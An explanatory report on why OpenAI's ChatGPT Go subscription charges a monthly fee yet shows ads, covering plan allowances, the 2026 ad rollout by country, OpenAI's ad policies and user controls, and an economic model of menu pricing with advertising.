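# Why ChatGPT Go charges a monthly fee and still shows ads

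## What ChatGPT Go is and how ads came to it

ChatGPT Go is the cheapest paid subscription to ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It costs $8 a month in the United States and less in some other countries. OpenAI also offers a Free plan, two more expensive plans for individuals called Plus and Pro, and separate plans for companies and schools. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT. Users on the Free and Go plans may see them, but Plus and Pro subscribers do not.

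Go is therefore an ad-supported plan with a fee. Why OpenAI sells such a plan, and who gains or loses by it, depends in part on what the $8 buys and whether subscribers knew about the ads when they signed up. Both answers vary, because the allowances changed a good deal during 2026 and ads arrived about three weeks after Go in the United States but about a year after it in India.

### The four plans

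On 16 January 2026, OpenAI made Go available everywhere ChatGPT operates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), Go subscribers got ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as Free users, a longer memory, and unlimited chat with GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model at the time. Because chat with that model was unlimited, the tenfold increase presumably mattered for uploads and images. Plus subscribers also got GPT-5.2 Thinking, for problems that need longer reasoning, as well as older models and the coding agent Codex. Pro subscribers got the most powerful model and early versions of new features.

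Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, found OpenAI's price grid confusing because it listed GPT-5.2 Thinking for every plan but omitted the limits that applied on Free and Go. The grid did show each plan's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

By October the prices of Go and Plus had not changed, but most of the other details had. The October rows below draw on Dupple's *ChatGPT Go vs Plus* (2026), a buyer's guide whose writers checked it against OpenAI's pricing page, and on two OpenAI help pages, *What is ChatGPT Go?* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

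| Plan | Date | US price a month | Main allowances | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Jan 2026 | $0 | A tenth of Go's uploads and images; limited messages; 16,000-token window | None yet; US test announced |
| Free | Oct 2026 | $0 | GPT-6 Luna; unlimited everyday text chats; limited tools | May appear |
| Go | Jan 2026 | $8 | Unlimited GPT-5.2 Instant; 32,000-token window | None yet; US test announced |
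| Go | Oct 2026 | $8 | GPT-6 Luna with a "Think" option; unlimited everyday text chats; more uploads, images and data analysis than Free; 54,000-token window, 256,000 for reasoning | May appear |
| Plus | Jan 2026 | $20 | GPT-5.2 Thinking; older models; Codex; 32,000-token window | None |
| Plus | Oct 2026 | $20 | GPT-6 Sol; fuller use of Codex and research tools; same windows as Go | None |
| Pro | Jan 2026 | $200 | GPT-5.2 Pro; 128,000-token window | None |
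| Pro | Oct 2026 | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Pro; three levels of usage | None |

The difference between Free and Go has shrunk. In January, the most obvious benefit of paying for Go was that it removed the message limit. By October, Free users also had unlimited everyday text chats on the same model, and the two plans had the same voice limits. The fee now buys a longer memory and more use of costlier features (images, file uploads, data analysis). Go has also gained features since its launch, including scheduled tasks and a limited amount of "deep research", in which ChatGPT searches many web pages and writes up the results. Dupple still advises most people to choose either Free or Plus.

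Upgrading from Go to Plus costs an extra $12 a month, which removes ads and adds the stronger model and the work tools. Go subscribers cannot pay a smaller amount to remove only the ads. Free users can choose an Ads-Free setting, which removes ads in return for fewer messages and fewer tools. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, this setting is not available on Go, so a subscriber who wants it must first switch back to Free.

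### Five months without ads

OpenAI first sold Go in India, in August 2025, for 399 rupees a month, which Willison converted to about $4.40. Indonesia followed in September. Gülen (2025) reported that by 9 October OpenAI had added 16 more Asian countries, including Bangladesh, Cambodia, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. By mid-January 2026, the plan was on sale in 171 countries, and ChatGPT did not yet show ads in any of them.

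OpenAI was already preparing ads, however. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the online advertising trade, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had interviewed candidates to lead an advertising team, and reports of mock-up ads came out in November 2025. On 2 December the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", which put advertising on hold so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT itself. People who bought Go that autumn therefore did so when OpenAI was working on ads but had not yet announced any.

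On 16 January 2026, OpenAI published two posts that covered both Go and the coming ads. One announced Go's worldwide launch, including the US price of $8, and discussed the ads below its list of Go's features. In the other, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo introduced Go to Americans and announced that the company would start testing ads in the United States within weeks, on Free and on Go. An American who read either post before subscribing would have known to expect ads.

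### From one country to 89

The first ads appeared on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the United States. OpenAI treated them as a pilot and added dated updates to its original announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). On 26 March it reported no change in its measures of consumer trust, said users seldom dismissed the ads, and named Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the next countries to get ads. Ads went live there on 16 and 17 April, according to The Keyword (2026).

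On 7 May OpenAI named five more countries: the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. PPC Land (2026) reported that British users began to see ads on 6 June, and that Japan and South Korea followed later that month. Brazil and Mexico took longer. On 6 August, Notebookcheck (2026) found that OpenAI listed its ad-booking tool as available to businesses in seven countries but still marked those two "Coming Soon". On 11 August OpenAI said that ads had launched in all five.

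The rollout then sped up. *OpenAI brings ads to free and Go ChatGPT users across the EEA*, by the marketing agency Relevant Audience, describes an email of 15 August in which OpenAI gave notice of ads on Free and Go in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Three days later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that ads would start the following week in 31 countries. Ads also came to India that week, the last of August. By the end of the month, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers could reach users in more than 40 countries.

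On 23 September, OpenAI extended ChatGPT ads to seven Asian markets, including Indonesia, the second country where it had sold Go. This brought the total to more than 60, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*. On 21 October it added 26 countries, bringing the total to 89, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The new countries included Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru, Nigeria, South Africa, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). Throughout the expansion, OpenAI showed ads only on the Free and Go plans.

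Go was on sale in 171 countries even before its American launch. Subtracting the countries with ads leaves more than 80 where, at that date, people could still buy Go and see no ads, as Indians could in 2025.

### What subscribers knew when they bought

How long a Go subscriber could have used the plan before any ads appeared depends heavily on the country.

| Country | Go on sale | Ads begin | Time between |
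|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 24 days |
| India | August 2025 | Late August 2026 | About a year |
| Indonesia | September 2025 | From 23 September 2026 | About a year |
| Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam | By 9 October 2025 | From 23 September 2026 | Over 11 months |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Pakistan | By 9 October 2025 | From 21 October 2026 | About a year |

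Ads were part of the offer to American subscribers from the first day, so anyone who did not want to pay $8 for a plan that would soon include ads could decline. People who subscribed in Jakarta or Delhi in the autumn of 2025 chose a plan that showed no ads, and OpenAI had not publicly said that it ever would. The statement that OpenAI "put ads on a paid plan" fits their case much better than the American one.

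An Indian who subscribed in, say, April 2026 falls between these groups, because they could have read about the American test and OpenAI's statement of 26 March that it hoped to expand to many more markets within the year. That was fair warning for anyone who followed the company's announcements, but most buyers of a $4 subscription probably do not. OpenAI's help page for the plan, *What is ChatGPT Go?*, was also sometimes out of date. On 8 October 2026, eight months after the first American ads, it still contained the sentence "We may start testing ads in ChatGPT Go in the future." By 3 November OpenAI had replaced that sentence with a notice that tests were under way in some regions. The pricing page was clearer. In October, as Dupple noted, it carried the warning that Go "may include ads".

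Go's billing terms limit the harm to existing subscribers. OpenAI charges for Go by the month, sells no annual plan, and lets subscribers cancel at any time, so a subscriber who disliked the ads lost at most one month's fee. But the fee stayed the same when the ads came in August 2026, at 399 rupees a month in India. Subscribers there did have newer models and more features by then, though Free users had also received a newer model and unlimited text chats.

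### India's free year

Many Go users in India, however, were not paying for it. In late October 2025 OpenAI announced a free year of Go for everyone in India who signed up during a promotional period beginning on 4 November, the day of its first developer event in Bengaluru. The offer also covered existing Indian subscribers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4*. OpenAI did not say when the period would end.

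There is little early evidence of what OpenAI told Indian users about ads. Telecom Talk's *OpenAI to Offer Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Subscription in India* (2025) quotes a company statement, taken from the news agency PTI, that offers Go "free for one full year" and sets the sign-up condition. The statement neither promises that the year would be ad-free nor reserves a right to add ads. The web address of OpenAI's help page on the Indian promotion now leads to the general page on Go, which includes the November notice about ad tests. On this evidence, OpenAI did not break a written promise to its Indian users, but it does not appear to have warned them about ads either.

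Some people on the free year of Go almost certainly saw ads. IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026), a news agency report of 27 August, describes a rollout to logged-in adults on both plans and mentions no exception for people who got Go for free. OpenAI's general rules on ads exclude some users, such as minors, but do not distinguish between Go users who pay and those who do not. According to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), the earliest free years ran out from 4 November 2026, so the first people to sign up had about ten weeks left when the ads began, and later ones had more. This is an inference from the rules and the dates, as IANS did not report any particular user's experience.

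Ads were OpenAI's only direct revenue from these users' Go plans, which made their Go much more like the Free plan with higher limits. When the free year ends, Go renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), and the user then pays a fee and may still see ads. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reported that OpenAI was offering three months at 99 rupees a month, about a quarter of the usual price, to certain Indian users who tried to cancel. The offer could appear after a user complained about the cost in the cancellation survey and chose Google's Gemini as the alternative. Users who accept it remain on an ad-supported plan.

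## What OpenAI's documents promise and what they leave out

OpenAI explains its ads to users mainly in a help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, and a few posts on its website. It has separate pages for advertisers. Together, these pages give a fairly full account of how OpenAI chooses an ad and what a user can do about it. Nearly all the rules are the same for Free and Go. The main exception is the Ads-Free setting, which only Free users can choose.

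### How an ad reaches a Go subscriber

According to OpenAI, ads may appear for people on Free and Go in the countries where it has launched them, but not for anyone it identifies as under 18. It identifies minors by the age on the account and, where available, by a model that predicts age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and what they generally talk about. Such predictions are sometimes wrong, so some adults on Go probably see no ads and some teenagers probably do.

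OpenAI also excludes some conversations from ads. It shows none in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory, or near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. Health and financial companies can still advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, but their ads are not allowed to appear next to sensitive conversations, such as one about the user's own illness. OpenAI does not accept political ads.

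The rule on sensitive topics has become slightly narrower. In January OpenAI excluded "sensitive or regulated topics" from ads and gave "health" as an example. By October the help page's version of the rule omitted "regulated" and listed "personal health" instead of "health". Under the new wording, OpenAI could show an ad beside a general question about nutrition, though it has not said that it does. It also has checks meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

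If both the account and the conversation qualify, OpenAI's ads system looks for an ad that fits the subject of the current chat and what the user seems to want. It checks each ad's title, text and landing page, along with any hints and targeting choices the advertiser has supplied. Someone asking about recipes might get an ad for grocery delivery. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that a custom language model interprets the user's intent over several turns of the conversation before an auction. The system can therefore respond to a need that emerges gradually and that a single search query might not reveal.

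With ad personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, memory and the user's history of hiding or clicking ads. Go's $8 fee buys a longer memory, among other things, and that memory may also give the ads system more information to use. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI launched ads without personalisation. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), published just after the European launch, therefore describes ads that depend on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories.

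Several ads often match the same chat, and OpenAI has changed its account of how it chooses between them. In its February post, OpenAI said it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. According to the October help page, the ad a subscriber sees now depends on a combination of factors, including relevance and advertisers' bids. Most online ad auctions weigh both.

Advertisers first paid for every thousand times an ad appeared. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced bids per click, where advertisers pay only when someone clicks. OpenAI says that by the end of August most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. The company has also tested placements that several advertisers share. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI would sell these by second-price auction, in which the highest bidder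 wins but pays roughly what the runner-up offered.

The winning ad normally appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a label, and OpenAI shows one such ad at a time. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced another position, a visual format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image, with a first test in the United States later that month. The user sees several pictures from one advertiser and can click through to its site. The ad disappears when the requested image is ready. On 26 October OpenAI opened the multi-image format as a beta to businesses that use its ad-booking tool, according to OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*.

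Go subscribers can generate more images than Free users. If OpenAI shows the visual format equally often on both plans, subscribers who use their full allowance will see more of these ads than Free users. OpenAI does not give a figure for ad load on either plan in any of these documents, or say that paying for Go reduces it. The difference in ad load is probably the most useful missing fact for someone deciding whether to subscribe.

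### What advertisers receive

Advertisers do not receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. They get totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. If a user writes to a business through an ad, the business sees only the messages sent to it. This limit has mattered more since September, when OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking the business's ad.

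OpenAI can keep conversations from advertisers because it matches ads to users itself. In an interview for AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising work, gave this as the main reason the company chooses which ads to show. An advertiser can therefore pay to reach people planning a garden fence without learning who they are.

OpenAI's sales pitch to businesses depends on the same conversations. *Advertise in ChatGPT* tells advertisers that people share "richer context" with ChatGPT and that this makes more personalised ads possible. The pitch is compatible with the privacy promise, which restricts what advertisers see but leaves OpenAI free to use the chat. Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) paraphrases the promise unkindly, saying that OpenAI will not sell users' data but will lease it in aggregate and target them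 personally. "Lease" is imprecise because the advertiser never holds the data, but the remark about targeting is fair wherever personalisation is on.

OpenAI now learns more about what users do after they leave ChatGPT. In January, Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) described reports that OpenAI would not track purchases and would offer advertisers only basic figures. By May, OpenAI had launched two tools that record whether someone who engaged with an ad went on to buy something or sign up. One is a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website, and the other is a direct link to the advertiser's own systems. OpenAI says advertisers still receive only aggregated results. But the help page's answer about what advertisers receive mentions "views and clicks" and calls the programme an "early test", so a subscriber who relied on it would not learn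 about purchase tracking.

### What the controls do

Free and Go users have the same controls over individual ads and personalisation. The table also includes Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not present as an ad control.

| Action | What it changes | Ads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an ad | Dismisses that ad; with personalisation on, can influence later choices | Other ads continue |
| Report an ad | Hides it and sends it to OpenAI for review | Other ads continue |
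| Turn off ad personalisation | Limits the system to the current chat and basics such as general location and language | Continue, perhaps less relevant |
| Turn off "Past chats and memory" for ads | Stops the use of past chats and memory; ad history can still count | Continue |
| Delete ads data | Clears ad history and topics, but no chats; OpenAI may keep the data for up to 30 days | Continue |
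| Use a Temporary Chat | Chats without using or updating memory | None in that chat |

Turning off personalisation has the largest effect on privacy, because older conversations then no longer affect the ads. It does little for someone who doesn't want to see ads at all, since a chat about running shoes can still produce an ad for running shoes. Deleting ads data has a more temporary effect, because if personalisation is still on, the system can start collecting a new history from the next ad.

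Users can open a menu on each ad to learn why they are seeing it, or to share it with ChatGPT and ask questions. By default, ChatGPT does not have access to the ads. Hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but ChatGPT treats a conversation about an ad like any other and may refer to it in later chats if the user lets it use chat history.

Some advertisers can now enter "Negative Phrases" to keep their ads out of conversations they consider unsuitable. The help page lists no similar control for users who want to keep a subject, such as a divorce or a job search, free of ads.

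Temporary Chat is the only one of these options that lets a Go subscriber avoid ads without changing plans. It works well enough for a single question but poorly for longer projects, because the user gives up memory, which is part of what the subscriber pays for.

### Leaving Go to lose the ads

Users on the Free plan can turn off ads by opening the ads settings and selecting "Change plan to go ad-free", then "Reduce message limits". They then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to*, which describes a test of the setting in August, called OpenAI evasive about the details. The choice is easy to reverse, and when users reach a limit, ChatGPT may offer to restore the larger allowance along with the ads.

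Go subscribers do not have this choice. They have to change plans to remove ads completely, according to OpenAI's help page. The options at US prices are as follows.

| Option | Monthly price | Change from Go | What happens to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on Go, with ads | $8 | None | Unchanged |
| Move to Free and choose Ads-Free | $0 | $8 less | Loses Go's allowances and some of Free's |
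| Move to Plus | $20 | $12 more | Gains a stronger model and fuller use of work tools |

ChatGPT is available without ads for free or for $20 a month on Plus, but not on the $8 Go plan. Neither ad-free option shows what removing the ads from Go alone would cost. Someone who wants Plus for its stronger model gets ad removal at no extra charge, but someone satisfied with Go's model has to pay for an upgrade they do not need.

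People buy Go for its higher limits, so lowering them in exchange for removing ads, as the Free plan does, would take away much of what they paid for. That is a plausible reason for OpenAI not to offer the same trade on Go. It could still offer a milder version, such as Go without ads and with half the image allowance, or charge a small supplement to remove ads. The company discusses neither option in these documents.

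Reports at launch disagreed about whether Go users could opt out of ads. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported in February that both Free and Go users could do so in return for fewer daily free messages, and attributed this to OpenAI. OpenAI's own post of 9 February limited the offer to "the Free tier", and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* also described it as an option for Free users only. The help page agrees, but the copy that spells out the rule for Go dates from October and is not evidence of what an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios eight months earlier. The simplest explanation is that Axios misread the post, since "fewer daily free messages" would be an odd offer to Go users, who pay for their messages.

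### The reasons OpenAI gives

OpenAI has justified the ads by citing the cost of running ChatGPT and its aim of widening access. In February it said that keeping Free and Go fast and reliable takes a lot of infrastructure and continuing investment, which ads help to fund. In January Fidji Simo wrote that ads would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, made the access argument at Davos a few days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quoted her as saying that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, not just "humanity who can pay".

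This is a good argument for ads on the Free plan, whose users bring in no subscription revenue. It is weaker for Go, whose subscribers already pay. Simo's phrase about fewer usage limits does apply to them. It suggests that the $8 fee does not cover the allowances OpenAI wants to offer, and that ads make up some of the difference. That may well be true, but OpenAI does not say in these documents what a Go subscriber costs it, how much of that cost the ads cover, or what it would charge for Go without them.

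The plan's history also complicates the argument from cost. OpenAI sold Go without ads for about a year in many countries, and in October it still did in others. It may have accepted losses there to attract subscribers or expected to add ads later, and either would be consistent with the stated reason. But the company could evidently sell the plan without ads for a long time, so infrastructure costs alone do not explain why it offers no ad-free version of Go at a higher price in the countries where it shows ads.

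OpenAI sometimes leaves Go out of its explanation of ads. In its August post on the growth of its advertising business, OpenAI wrote that "an advertising-supported free tier" keeps ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week, but did not mention the paid plan that also carries ads. None of these documents directly explains why the $8 fee does not remove ads.

### What Altman said before the ads

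Sam Altman had earlier given a reason for preferring fees to ads, which makes the omission more noticeable. In March 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), "I kind of hate ads just as an aesthetic choice." He liked that people paid for ChatGPT and knew that advertisers did not influence its answers. He said that when he paid for a service, he knew he was not the product. When asked, he said he thought OpenAI could cover its computing needs without ads.

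Altman went further at Harvard that year, according to Tubefilter, calling ads a "last resort" as a business model and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". He also said that ads tend to set a company's incentives against those of its users. Tubefilter reports that he planned for richer users to pay for access so that others could use ChatGPT for free. It dates the talk to October 2024, but this was most likely the 1 May talk that Harvard Magazine (2024) covered without reporting the comments on ads.

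Altman never promised that there would be no ads. In the podcast interview, when Fridman was reluctant to rule them out completely, Altman replied that he wasn't ruling them out either and just had "a bias against them". He thought some form of advertising probably suited language models. His position then softened. Search Engine Land, a trade news site, reports that in a later interview he suggested a fee of about 2% on purchases made through ChatGPT's research tool, with no payment for placement. The Keyword reported that in 2025, on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, he said he was "not totally against" advertising.

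Ads on the Free plan are consistent with most of this, if one accepts that OpenAI had reached the last resort. Go is harder to reconcile. Altman described two groups, people who pay and people whom the payers support. Go subscribers pay, yet OpenAI also earns money by showing them ads, which is the arrangement he said he was glad to avoid as a customer.

### The five principles applied to Go

In January OpenAI published five principles for its advertising, and the help page repeats them in shorter form. The principles apply to ChatGPT as a whole and do not mention Go.

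OpenAI says, under "mission alignment", that it pursues advertising to make AI more accessible. Ads on Go would serve this aim if they kept the price lower, or the allowances higher, than they would be without ads. Outsiders cannot check whether they do without the cost figures that OpenAI leaves out. Go's price in India did not fall when the ads arrived.

"Answer independence" means that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that ads run on systems separate from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. The ads system does use the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, to choose an ad. Answer independence is probably the most important of the five promises for anyone who asks ChatGPT what to buy, but subscribers have to take it on trust because OpenAI describes no independent audit of it in these documents. OpenAI has begun pilots with two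 outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, but they concern brand suitability, meaning whether an ad's surroundings suit the advertiser.

Battelle suspected that OpenAI had left itself room to retreat, and pointed to a sentence in the February post that said the company would add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. He was right to expect a more elaborate system, as the click bidding, visual ads and sponsored agents of the following months showed. None of these by itself breaks the promise about answers, which OpenAI repeated at the end of the same post and said would "always remain true". OpenAI made no such promise about where ads would appear, saying only that it would start by testing them at the bottom of answers.

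OpenAI's "conversation privacy" principle limits what advertisers receive. Go subscribers get the same protection as Free users, and their monthly fee does not further restrict the data OpenAI uses to select ads.

Under "long-term value", OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Charging advertisers for clicks and purchases fits the first claim reasonably well, because a long conversation that leads to neither earns OpenAI nothing from ads priced that way. The second claim is hard to test. OpenAI has reported that its measures of trust held up, but it has not said what result would lead it to show fewer ads or remove them from a paid plan.

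The "choice and control" principle bears most directly on Go. In January OpenAI promised that users would always have some means of avoiding ads, and said that one of these would be "a paid tier that's ad-free". One such tier, at any price, is enough to keep that promise, so OpenAI doesn't have to offer an ad-free version of every paid plan. Go doesn't breach the principle, since its subscribers can leave Go for Plus or for the Ads-Free setting.

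The October version promises a little more. It refers to ad-free paid tiers in the plural and adds the free option with lower limits, so OpenAI now appears committed to keeping the Ads-Free setting as well. It still does not cap the price of avoiding ads or name the plans that must stay ad-free.

OpenAI separately says that Plus accounts "will not have ads", but it does not say "always". When the ads began in February, Axios listed the future of Plus and Pro as something to watch. If OpenAI later put ads on Plus but not on Pro, it would break its assurance to Plus subscribers but still keep its January promise to offer a paid tier without ads.

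## Why economic theory allows a plan with both a fee and ads

OpenAI has not said why Go shows ads despite its $8 fee, but economists have a general explanation. A company that sells several plans can charge more for the best one if the cheaper ones are clearly worse, and ads make a plan worse while also earning money. Economists have modeled this mathematically in several papers, including one from October 2026 about AI chatbots. In theory, a company can earn more by charging a fee and showing ads on the same plan than by choosing between them.

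### Menu pricing

A company would like to charge each customer as much as that customer is willing to pay, but it cannot tell how much that is. The usual solution is menu pricing, in which the company offers several versions at different prices and customers sort themselves by what they choose. But people who would pay a lot for the best version can always buy a cheaper one, and many will if it is nearly as good.

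The standard theory comes from a 1978 paper by Mussa and Rosen. Bergemann and Bonatti (2023) restate its simplest case, with two kinds of buyer, in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*. Suppose there are equal numbers of casual users, who value each unit of quality at 2, and keen users, who value it at 3. Providing quality q costs the seller q²/2. The seller has three obvious options.

| Versions on sale | Price to casual user | Price to keen user | Profit from one of each |
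|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 2 and quality 3 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Quality 1 and quality 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Quality 3 only | Does not buy | 9 | 4.5 |

The best version, quality 3, is worth 9 to the keen user. But if quality 2 sells for 4, the keen user can buy it and come out 2 ahead, so the seller can't charge more than 7 for quality 3. If the seller cuts the cheap version to quality 1 and sells it for 2, the keen user comes out only 1 ahead by buying it, so the seller can charge up to 8 for quality 3.

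The seller therefore makes the cheap version worse than it would if it could tell the two buyers apart, but doesn't change the best version. Bergemann and Bonatti's formula gives the same qualities, 1 and 3. Like the cut in quality, ads can make a cheap plan less tempting to people who would pay for a more expensive one, and advertisers pay the seller to show the ads.

### A model of plans and ads for an AI service

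*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) applies this reasoning to a company that sells access to a language model. For each plan, the company chooses a quality q, an ad load α between 0 (no ads) and 1 (the maximum), and a price. Quality means anything that uses computing power, such as a stronger model, longer reasoning or a bigger allowance. Go's larger image and upload limits would count as higher quality than Free's.

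Users differ in one respect, θ (theta), which measures how much they value quality. It runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. A user's benefit from a plan, before paying for it, is

θq(1 − δα)

where δ (delta) is the share of the quality that a full ad load destroys. If δ is 0.6, a user who sees the maximum number of ads keeps only 40% of the quality. Ji and colleagues have two sorts of damage in mind. Advertising may bias the answers, or make users trust them less, and worries about privacy may lead users to withhold information that the assistant needs. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads do not influence answers, only the lost trust and the withheld information apply to ChatGPT.

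The company's ad revenue from a user is

λqα + r̄(α − α²/2)

The first term reflects the idea that better service makes ads more valuable, because a richer conversation reveals more about what the user might buy. The size of this effect is λ (lambda). The second term is ad revenue that doesn't depend on the quality of the service. Its size is set by r̄, and each increase in the ad load adds less to it than the one before. Providing quality costs q²/2 per user, as in the example with two buyers.

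When the company improves a cheap plan, it can charge that plan's users more and may earn more from ads, but it has to give users of more expensive plans a better deal to keep them from switching down. Adding ads makes the cheap plan less attractive to those users, so the company can charge them more. For users in the lower half of the range, with θ below 0.5, this extra revenue from more expensive plans exceeds the fees the company loses by making the cheap plan worse, so these users get the full ad load. Further up the range, the lost fees matter more, so the company reduces the ads and eventually removes them.

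The best menu for the company has up to four groups of users, and three values of θ separate them:

- Useful service begins at ½ − λ/(2(1 − δ)).
- The ad load starts to fall at ½ + λ/(2δ).
- Ads disappear at the value of θ where (2θ − 1)[(2θ − 1)δ − λ] equals r̄.

### A fee of 0.03 with a full load of ads

Ji and colleagues illustrate the model with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r̄ = 0.15. Putting these values into their formulas gives the following menu, with fees in the model's units of value, not dollars.

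| Group | Range of θ | Quality | Ad load | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful service | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | Full | None |
| Full ads | 0.25 to 0.67 | Up to 0.33 | Full | Up to 0.06 |
| Some ads | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.33 to 0.69 | Falls from full to none | 0.06 to 0.50 |
| No ads | 0.85 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 | None | 0.50 to 0.79 |

Everyone with θ between 0.25 and 0.85 pays a fee and sees ads. The middle user, at θ = 0.5, gets quality 0.2 with a full ad load. The ads reduce that quality by 60%, to 0.08, which is worth 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 to this user. The company can't charge the full 0.04, because the user could switch to a slightly worse and cheaper plan. It has to leave the user 0.01 of that value to prevent the switch, so the fee is 0.03.

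The company spends 0.02 on computing for this user and earns 0.115 from the ads. The fee alone covers the cost of the service, and the ads bring in almost four times as much as the fee. The company could charge this user more for an ad-free version, but it would have to cut the prices of higher plans to stop other users from switching to it. At θ = 0.5 these two effects cancel exactly, so the company keeps the ads because removing them would only lose it the 0.115.

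### Who gains and who loses

Ji and colleagues compare this menu with the best menu of ad-free subscriptions the company could offer.

| User | Fee without ads on any plan | Fee with the ad menu | Net benefit without ads | Net benefit with the ad menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | No useful service | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| θ = 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| θ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

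The middle user is slightly better off, because a company that relied on subscriptions would offer nothing useful to anyone in the lower half of the range. Advertising makes it worthwhile to serve some of them. The user at 0.75 pays less than half as much as before but is still worse off, because quality falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and ads at 71% of the maximum reduce it further, to about 0.24.

The top user's loss is less obvious. This person pays about 5% more for the same ad-free service. Without ads, the lower plans would be good enough to keep the top price at 0.75. Ads make those plans worse, so switching down is less attractive and the company can charge more. Every ad-free subscriber in the example pays the same extra amount, just under 0.04. Similarly, ads on Go could let OpenAI charge more for Plus, even though Plus subscribers never see them.

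In the example, 42% of users gain, 33% lose, and the bottom quarter get nothing useful either way. The losses outweigh the gains, so the average benefit per person falls from about 0.042 to 0.035, while the company's profit rises from about 0.083 to 0.144. Ji and colleagues prove that the sum of user benefit and profit always rises under their assumptions, as long as some plans remain ad-free, but users as a group can be better or worse off depending on the numbers.

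A limit on ads doesn't always help users either. In the worked example, lowering the maximum slightly would reduce users' total benefit, because some people near the bottom would lose their useful service. With more damaging and more lucrative ads (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, r̄ = 0.18), Ji and colleagues find that a cap at 78% of the maximum gives users more benefit than a ban or no limit.

### Free, Go and Plus as three groups

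The worked example has no equivalent of ChatGPT's Free plan, since anyone who pays nothing gets nothing useful. Ji and colleagues also study a simpler version with three equal groups of users, which is closer to what OpenAI sells. The lowest group will not pay anything, so any service it gets has to be free.

In one example of this version, they set θ = ⅔ for the middle group and θ = 1 for the top group, with δ = 0.8 and r̄ = 0.2. They vary λ, the extra ad revenue from better service. Setting λ to 0.4 gives these plans.

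| Group | Quality | Ad load | Fee | Fee if no plan had ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.13 | Full | None | No useful service |
| Middle | 0.47 | Full | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| High | 1 | None | 0.95 | 0.89 |

This resembles the pattern of Free, Go and Plus: a limited free plan with ads, a better plan with a small fee and ads, and a much more expensive plan without ads. The middle group pays for higher quality but doesn't see fewer ads. The top price is again higher than it would be without advertising.

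The number of plans changes as λ rises. Below about 0.27, serving the low group isn't worth the risk that others will switch down, so only two useful plans exist. Between 0.27 and 0.93 there are three. Above 0.93, the middle and high groups both get the best quality the company can technically provide and a full ad load. Their plans are then identical and can't have different prices, so they merge. At about 1.27 the low group joins them, and everyone uses one free plan with a full ad load.

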